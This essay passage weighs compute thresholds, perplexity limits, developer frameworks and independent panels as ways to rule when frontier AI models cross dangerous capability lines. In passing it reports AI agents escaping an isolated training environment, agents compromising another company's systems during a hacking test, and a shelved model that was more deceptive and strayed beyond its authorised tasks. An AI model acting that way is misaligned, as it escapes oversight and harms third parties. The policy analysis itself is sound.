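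The people who set a numerical threshold do so before they know which models will cross it. Companies can lobby over the number, but they have to do that once, for the whole industry. If a panel rules on one model at a time, each developer has a new reason to pressure the panel whenever a valuable product is awaiting a decision.

Deciding by a measured number can also be quick, whereas the panel in the invented payments example ruled in September on a model that had finished training in March. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model, can be measured before training starts. A rule based on training compute can therefore apply before the model has any abilities.

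A compute figure is also fairly easy to check. An inspector can compare it with the number of chips the developer used and how long they ran, whereas testing for a dangerous skill takes specialists and often weeks of work. A small firm far below the threshold can see for itself that it has no obligations.

Competition is another reason to let a number decide. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped work on its strongest models for a time in September, after one of its AI agents broke out of an isolated training environment. OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors because of the pause, and its leaders want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. A number suits such rules because rivals who distrust each other's judgement may still accept the same calculation.

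Defenders of this view can accept that relying on any such number will lead to wrong decisions about some models. Panels also make mistakes, and applying a crude rule on time may do less harm than waiting six months for a better ruling.

### Compute thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They must test these models (including by attacking them), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Such capabilities are hard to observe directly, so Article 51 presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication.

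Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold or learning that it will. In the notification, it can argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, based on factors such as the model's size, test results and number of business users. The developer can ask for a reassessment six months after the designation.

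These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in September 2026, according to Toh and Jain.

The Act keeps the marker separate from the thing it marks, as geologists do. The threshold is a level of ability, and compute is a marker that helps the Commission find the models that have reached it. Providers can rebut a false alarm, and the Commission can designate a model that the compute test missed. Both corrections require judgement, so only the compute test is automatic.

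President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also uses 10²⁶, as does New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Both laws apply their strictest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Neither has an equivalent of the EU's rebuttal or designation, so they come closer to a purely automatic trigger.

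### An invented model near the line

Suppose a developer trains a model with 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on 13 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. Training compute is therefore roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens:

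6 × (1.2 × 10¹¹) × (1.3 × 10¹³) = 9.36 × 10²⁴

The model is 6% below the European line. Suppose the developer had used an earlier model of the same size to write 3 trillion of those tokens. Writing a token takes only the prediction step, so this would add 2 × (1.2 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹²), or 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Under the Act's recitals, generating synthetic training data counts towards the total, as does fine-tuning. The total would then be 1.008 × 10²⁵, and the developer would have two weeks to notify the Commission.

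A different design would put the model far below the compute threshold. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this one used 20 billion of its 120 billion, the main training run would take about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, though the model might be nearly as capable.

The same amount of compute also produces a more capable model each year. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over those years, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 1/44 as much compute as in 2019 to get the same result. Their largest training runs used a millionth of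 the compute at which the EU sets its threshold, so the rate for leading models could be quite different.

A fixed threshold of 10²⁵ becomes too lax if it is meant to catch a fixed danger, such as the skill to break into payment systems, because developers can reach that skill with less and less compute. But the same threshold becomes too strict under the Act's own definition, which compares a model with the most advanced ones. As the leading models improve, a model that only just reaches 10²⁵ falls further behind them.

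### Perplexity and OpenAI's proposal

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down together. He left open how to measure the pace, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) notes. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist offered an answer in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argued for using perplexity to compare developers and inform shared safety standards.

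Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The model processes a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Say the four tokens that actually came next had been given probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The loss is the average of the natural logarithms of these probabilities, with the minus sign dropped, which is 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here exactly 4, so the predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model might have assigned probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, for a loss of 0.87 and a perplexity of about 2.4.

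OpenAI publishes its models' loss, also called log-perplexity. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, the uncertainty of a coin toss.

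A limit on loss would avoid one weakness of a limit on compute, because loss measures what training achieved: a developer that finds a more efficient method gets a lower loss and comes closer to the limit. A researcher at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made this point in a personal comment and considered perplexity much better than compute alone. The comment appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase.

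Eight days after Pachocki's post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a policy based on the measure in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It would limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Constantin reports that they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and wanted the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

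That is harsh for a first proposal, but the gaps matter a great deal. A threshold with no stated value can't trigger anything. Even with a value, the loss would determine only when a company had to stop, and somebody would still have to judge whether its safeguards were good enough to continue.

### How fast the number can move

METR analysed OpenAI's figures within two days. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used the losses of 13 models on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of the models' training. They fitted two straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster.

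A trigger would give much less warning at the newer rate than at the older one. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months, instead of a little under three years.

The cause of the change is uncertain. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up its basic training for two years. On this account, the company fixed the problem around March 2026 and then applied two years of ordinary research progress at once. This explanation fits the timing, though gw does not claim to know that it is true. Mowshowitz also reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens, and a suspicion from the philosopher Toby Ord that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the amount of test text is small.

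If gw is right, the fast rate may not last. That would matter for a forecast but less for a trigger, since a company that reaches 0.70 by catching up has still reached 0.70. It would be more serious if the fast rate were an artefact, because the trigger would then respond to a change in the measuring method.

### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and praised loss as a research tool, but said it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

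First, loss misses much of what makes a model capable. Developers train models in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and loss measures how well it does so. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as coding and science problems, and training rewards good results. Loss doesn't depend on this second stage. It also doesn't fall when a model reasons step by step before answering, according to overfeed.news, which cites Pachocki's post.

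oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out figures from Kaplan's reply, with scores on a capability index called AECI:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If the companies had agreed on a limit of 0.89, it would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, even though o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

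Kaplan works for a competitor, and the choice of index could affect the size of these gaps. But Mowshowitz, who favours publishing loss figures, reads OpenAI's graph much the same way. Loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers can change the number by changing what they train on or how they format the test. The third is that a limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites another point from Anthropic's reply, that companies could spend the time at a limit finding better ways to train and then move quickly once the limit rose.

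### How a developer could game the number

Developers normally want a low loss, but a developer close to a limit wants a high loss. There are many ways to make a model look bad at predicting a particular text.

The simplest way for a developer to avoid crossing a loss threshold is to change how text is split into tokens. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* warns that this choice directly affects the score. Suppose a model's losses on a passage add up to 36. If the developer splits the passage into 45 tokens, the average loss is 0.80. If the developer splits it into 40, the average is 0.90. If the threshold is crossed when average loss falls below 0.85, the first version crosses it and the second doesn't, though both predict the passage equally well. Regulators could close this loophole by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead.

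Other methods would be harder to stop. If the test text is computer code, a developer could leave most code out of pretraining and teach it during reinforcement learning. The loss would stay high while the finished model programmed well. A company that wants to stay under the limit and still sell a good product will tend to find such methods even without intending to cheat.

OpenAI's published figures come from a period when it had no such reason to keep its losses high. The past link between loss and ability may therefore weaken once a duty depends on the loss. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors be free to define their own metrics and criteria, and that they protect these against gaming. An auditor measuring perplexity could choose the text, keep it secret and run the test itself on the model from before reinforcement learning. That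 would help with the tokens and the format, but not if the developer shifted effort to the later stages of training.

### Would either number make a good marker?

Geologists want a boundary's primary marker to be sharp and recognisable in many parts of the world, and to coincide with the change the boundary is meant to mark. Plutonium met the first two criteria very well, but the Anthropocene proposal failed largely over the third.

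Compute is a precise measure once the law has settled what to count, although the invented model shows how much the total depends on the accounting. It is also fairly comparable between companies, because a multiplication counts the same wherever the chips are. But it is only loosely related to ability, and the relationship weakens as methods improve. Toh and Jain conclude that compute should set a floor for how strictly regulators treat a model, and that tests of dangerous capabilities should count most at the upper boundary. That seems right, and it fits well with the EU's power to designate models below the compute threshold.

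Loss gives a precise figure too, but it falls gradually, with no distinct point like the layer at Crawford Lake where plutonium clearly starts to rise. It is also hard to compare between companies at present. oaoage explains that each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare the slopes of two companies' curves but not the levels. A limit of 0.70 at OpenAI would mean something different at Anthropic. Measuring loss on a shared test text could largely fix this.

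The harder problem is linking loss to ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Developers can say in hindsight that groundbreaking mathematics came at about 0.76, but they can't yet say which abilities will arrive at 0.70, so anyone who set the limit there wouldn't know which abilities it corresponded to. The old Aeronian boundary in Wales had a similar fault, because its marker turned out to belong to a later level than geologists had thought. Geologists could take their time moving that boundary, but a company that trains past a badly placed limit may already have built the dangerous model.

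### Updating the number

Defenders of automatic triggers reply that legislators can update thresholds. Article 51 lets the Commission amend the 10²⁵ figure as algorithms and hardware improve. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on SB 53's definitions by January 2027 and every year after. The limits in OpenAI's proposal are also meant to evolve.

A compute threshold needs some updating. Geologists freeze a new boundary for ten years. If a compute threshold were frozen for that long and efficiency kept improving at the rate Patel and Han found, the compute needed for a given ability would fall more than 500-fold during the freeze.

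But every revision gives companies another chance to lobby, and by then they know which of their models are close to the line. Frequent updates would bring back much of the case-by-case pressure that the number was supposed to prevent. A schedule could avoid this. For example, the law might halve a compute line every year unless the regulator published reasons to do something else. That is close to Patel and Han's rate, and it would keep the trigger automatic. The weakness is that someone has to forecast the rate. By METR's figures, a schedule for loss limits based on the trend from 2022 to 2025 would have been wrong by a factor of seven within months.

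The other remedy is to use several numbers. Kaplan wants measures of overall capability, of the ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of that research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. A developer would find it harder to game all of these than just one. But the rule would have to specify in advance what happens when only some of the measures indicate that the threshold has been crossed. If any one measure is enough to trigger the duties, the decision stays automatic but there are more false alarms. If officials weigh the measures against each other, the decision depends on their judgment, as it would with an expert panel.

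## The view that developers should decide, with outside checks

The people who know most about a new model work for the company that built it, and at present they also make most of the decisions about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one calls for. Under all three frameworks, the company itself makes the decision.

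### Why the developer is well placed

A model can do harm before its release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an incident in which AI agents taking a hacking test inside OpenAI compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. An outside body that ruled only on finished products would have had no authority over that test. The developer can stop a training run the same day it finds a problem.

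The developer also has the best evidence. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers estimate what a determined attacker could get a model to do by using a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds and giving it the best available tools. An outsider with a customer's access would mostly measure the model's refusals. Staff can also repeat a test at several points in training, before outsiders have a product to examine.

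Giving outsiders the same access is risky because they must then guard it as carefully as the developer does. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that government agencies and safety organisations would test the company's next model, and that OpenAI would recommend security controls to them for the riskier work.

Defenders of this view can doubt that companies are impartial and still let them rule first, relying on publication, outside reviewers and the law to catch bad rulings afterwards. The legal check is weak so far. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer breaks its own framework, but Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is unclear what counts as a violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue,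 the smallest that the strictest rules cover, the maximum fine per violation is 0.2% of that revenue.

### How Anthropic reaches a ruling

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. One covers AI that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical and biological weapons, and another covers AI that could replace the few experts able to develop new ones. The other two cover sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and the automation of research.

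Anthropic rules on capability thresholds in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Its specialists assess the models and draft the report. Colleagues then look for weaknesses in the draft, and trusted outsiders usually comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether development or release can go ahead.

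They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, only after deciding. The one exception is that the board and the Trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that competitors' models already pose similar risks.

Anthropic must publish a separate analysis, without waiting for its next report, when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must do the same within thirty days of finding that a model in internal use poses much greater risks of sabotage or automated research.

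The public gets a redacted version of the Risk Report, while at least 200 employees see all of it. Outside reviewers, if there are any, receive a nearly complete copy and have thirty days to publish their comments. They can criticise the reasoning and the redactions, but they can't block a release.

This review is compulsory only when the redactions are significant and the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded is past the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's own ruling therefore also determines whether outsiders must check it. If the company wrongly concluded that a model had not crossed the threshold, it would escape compulsory review when that review was most needed. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to ask for a review at any time, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. This closes much of the gap, provided the trustees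 know enough to ask for a review.

### How OpenAI reaches a ruling

OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds in each field. A "High" model makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and needs safeguards before release. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of threat, and needs safeguards during development as well. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

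OpenAI staff begin with automated tests. Reaching a preset score on a test suggests that the model may have crossed a threshold, but the scores alone don't decide whether it has. Staff report the results in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies and outside evaluations. It then considers a second report, on safeguards, and recommends what to do.

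At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review it, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI publishes its test results and the reasons for its decision when it releases a major model, though it may redact or summarise them.

The Safety Advisory Group is much less independent than a geological subcommission. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members to one-year terms, decides whether to renew them, and chooses the chair. The framework sets no quorum or required majority, and the chair makes any final decisions for the group. Leaders may also decide without the group, so that it cannot "filibuster". These rules are reasonable for an advisory committee and allow quick decisions. But a member who often advised against launches would need to be reappointed by the executives they had disappointed.

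In May 2026 OpenAI published a companion document on how its practices fit Californian and European law. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, sets thresholds called critical capability levels. The company's tests have alert thresholds below these levels, so that an alert leaves time to prepare. Once a model reaches a critical capability level, the company must write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. One of its own governance bodies must find that case adequate before general release.

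Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, from August 2025, reported an alert of this kind for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An alert lets the company prepare without ruling on whether the model has crossed the threshold. It also postpones that ruling, and the same company decides for how long.

### Acting without proof

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which combined tighter security against theft of the model with filters that block help with weapons. Anthropic said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make such weapons, though it had not established that the model could. It had ruled out this risk for every earlier model.

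The decision followed from a change Anthropic made in October 2024. Before then, it had relied on tests specified in advance. Afterwards, it had to show that a model was far enough from the threshold, and if it could not, the effect was the same as if the model had crossed the threshold.

OpenAI took the same approach on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. It treated the agent as High in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Coulton (2025) writes in *OpenAI* that by December the company was planning as though new models in general could pose a high risk. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

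These decisions are good evidence for the developers' side. Both companies built filters and security, and put up with some irritated customers, before anyone had proved that they needed to and without a law requiring it. However, both launches went ahead, so neither company had to give up a product. A ruling that kept a finished model off the market for six months would be a harder test.

### The first Critical ruling

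The unreleased model Astra came closer to being that test. On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model, and it told the public the next day. Under the framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction.

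OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Twenty-five days later, on 1 September, the company ruled that Astra had crossed the threshold.

Astra had scored 100% on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. All were in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

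An outside agency seems unlikely to restrict a company's internal work within days of the first worrying results. OpenAI also gave its own product the most serious label it had.

But OpenAI declared the crossing and judged the safeguards good enough for release in the same announcement. The launch followed two days later, accompanied by OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI described Astra's ability in the wording of the first test for Critical, which requires exploits in "many" critical systems, but the evidence it gave came from a browser, an operating system and a JavaScript engine. It may have had more evidence than it described. It also did not say what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended or whether anyone disagreed, whereas a geological proposal has to report the votes for and against at every earlier stage.

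It is also unclear whether OpenAI followed its own framework, which requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) still described the update as future work, while some Astra training was continuing under the new security rules. OpenAI complied if those rules count as the missing standard, but otherwise the halt was only partial, and OpenAI itself judged which was the case.

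The company did put off a good deal of work, pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and delaying its largest planned run until 28 August. But the two-week pause was a response to the Hugging Face incident, so it wasn't a result of the threshold.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

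This is the best evidence that a developer will sometimes rule against a product it wants to sell. The tests concerned what the model tended to do, not what it was able to do, so this isn't an example of a capability threshold at work. The original Astra had crossed the Critical threshold and gone on sale two days after the ruling. So far, OpenAI's alignment standards have blocked more launches than its capability thresholds have.

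### Commercial interest and moving thresholds

A company that decides whether its own model has crossed a threshold has money at stake in the answer. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses extra computing equal to about 20% of the work it monitors, and customers may go elsewhere if a launch is delayed. The assessors also depend on the company. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), from August, covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had a month earlier disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

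Competition also affects the written rules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's April 2025 rewrite dropped an earlier promise not to release any model above "medium" risk. The new version let OpenAI release High models with safeguards, and even Critical ones if a rival had already released something similar. The change was a little less drastic than it sounds, because OpenAI used to score a model with its safeguards in place and now scores the ability and the safeguards separately. If a rival releases a dangerous model, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

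Critics also complain that companies rewrite thresholds as their models approach them. This complaint is easier to check for Anthropic than for other companies because Anthropic keeps a public record of its revisions.

| Date | Change by Anthropic | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided leads to more testing, no longer automatically to stronger safeguards | The ability, at the level first chosen, did not justify ASL-3 |
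| March 2025 | No more promise to define the next level's tests before building models at the current level | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
| 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model, and the main threats do not depend on theft |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's own plans separated from what it recommends for the whole industry | A company that paused alone could leave the least careful to set the pace |
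| July 2026 | The AI research threshold is not crossed if overall progress is steady or slowing | The threshold is meant to catch runaway self-improvement |

The change of 14 May 2025 looks worst, because Anthropic narrowed the security standard eight days before it put ASL-3 into effect and had to meet that standard. Its reasoning may well be sound, because someone seeking help with a weapon is more likely to get past the model's filters than to obtain a stolen copy of the model. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic made the change because of that argument or because of the deadline.

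An example helps explain the July 2026 change. Anthropic looks for a doubling in the pace of AI progress. If progress normally multiplies the effective computing behind a model by 9 each year, doubling the pace would produce two years of progress in one, multiplying it by 81 (9 × 9). But if researchers were running out of ideas, the yearly figure might fall to 3 without AI tools and stay at 9 with them. The tools would have doubled the pace, since 3 × 3 is 9, but overall progress would be no faster than before, so the threshold would not have been crossed.

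Anthropic's argument for this is fair, since steady progress is not an explosion. However, AI would by then be doing much of the research. Outsiders would most want a review at that point, and the compulsory review depends on this threshold. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to put into practice, and had already revised it in April.

One revision from the same period gave the Trust more power over reviews, so not every change loosened the policy. Freezing thresholds for ten years, as geologists do with boundaries, would also lock in early mistakes. A more practical rule would forbid changes to a threshold or its safeguards while the company is assessing a model against them. This rule would have few drawbacks, and it would have removed the doubt about May 2025.

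### How the frameworks score

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, assessed the frameworks of twelve companies. They used 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on each criterion, and gave supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement with each of the 780 scores.

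Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score from copying the best of the twelve |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

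The gap is widest for governance, which covers who decides and who checks. Companies could close most of it without any new science by making promises that others in the industry have already made. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks don't clearly specify who makes the final decision or who can veto it.

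All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, the amount of risk they are prepared to accept, often because they used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. OpenAI's requirement that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk has the same fault. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch judged the new framework better structured than the old one but not much of a commitment, because OpenAI does not state how sure it must be that the safeguards work.

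More exact wording can delay the finding that a threshold has been crossed. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical self-improvement is that a model brings about a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. Two people could agree on whether that had happened, but only after months of such progress. OpenAI pairs this test with an earlier sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", but that description is vague.

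The scores rate companies' written promises, which may differ from how responsibly the companies behave. The nuclear industry's practices are also a demanding standard for AI companies, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its 34% score describes a document that is no longer in force. The assessment still supports the complaint about vagueness, because a promise that nobody can check is a poor basis for an official ruling.

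### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside checks depend on what a company's staff are allowed to tell outsiders. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

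The three dispute OpenAI's account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

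No independent finding has settled who is right. Companies need rules about secrets, and a well-meaning researcher can break them. But even by OpenAI's account, the company wrote the rules on sensitive information, investigated the suspected breach and imposed the penalty. Employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will now tend to say less, and evaluators are unlikely to ask about a worrying result if nobody has mentioned it.

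Anthropic's policy offers some protection against this. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and the company promises not to retaliate. It also promises that non-disparagement agreements will not stop people from raising safety concerns in public. These promises protect complaints about safety better than they protect the everyday exchange of results with an evaluator.

### The companies' answers

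Five weeks after the dismissals, OpenAI began letting outside assessors work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first assessors. The protocols cover discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. This directly addresses the problem of access, but how well it works will depend on whether the assessors can publish findings that OpenAI dislikes.

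The companies can answer concerns about their commercial interest by pointing to setbacks they have already accepted for the sake of caution. In August OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought great cost and delays to its research, and in September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

On moving thresholds, they reply that early versions contained mistakes that only practice could reveal. Anthropic found, for example, that a rule to test every three months led its teams to test more often but less thoroughly. When it announced the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, accepts part of this defence in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It would rather a company be honest about its constraints than keep commitments it won't follow. But it also notes that the new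 reports still rely largely on the company's own word, and it worries that competitors will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Neither company argues that developers should go on setting the standards alone. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and shared rules on reporting incidents. Anthropic goes further in its policy. It says that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. It thinks it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

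## The view that an independent panel should decide

Anthropic thinks third parties should probably judge developers' safety arguments. Supporters of an independent panel would also let outsiders decide the earlier question of whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### Why a panel

The first argument for a panel is the legal principle that nobody should judge a case in which they have a stake. The argument holds even if executives are honest. OpenAI had to decide whether its evidence about Astra covered "many" critical systems while it was preparing to sell the model. It chose the stricter label, but if it had interpreted "many" differently, outsiders would have had little evidence to dispute the choice.

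A panel can also weigh evidence that no formula captures. Astra scored 100% on a test whose answers may have been in its training data. A trigger tied to that test would have counted the score without adjustment. Experts could discount it, ask for a new test, or give more weight to a single unexpected break-in than to a page of benchmark results.

Brundage and colleagues think that publishing the evidence is not enough and that somebody has to examine it on the public's behalf, because companies have good reasons to keep much of it secret and the rest takes expertise to interpret.

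Panels also make mistakes, but a disinterested panel should err in both directions, while a developer's errors are likely to favour the finding that lets the launch go ahead.

### The panel that was to rule on AGI

OpenAI and Microsoft once included such a panel in a contract. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause's wording through the companies' announcements. OpenAI's charter of April 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI" technologies in 2019, and for years Microsoft's commercial rights were set to end once OpenAI achieved AGI. The charter's definition is fine for a mission statement, but using it as a contract term could easily lead to a lawsuit because it doesn't specify how to measure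 "most" or who measures it.

In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a financial test in 2023. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Applying this test would still require judgment, because whether systems *can* generate future profits is a forecast, and the two companies could easily disagree about it. Profit is also a poor measure of general ability. A company might earn $100 billion from a popular but limited product, or fail to earn it from a true AGI because competitors sold something similar for less.

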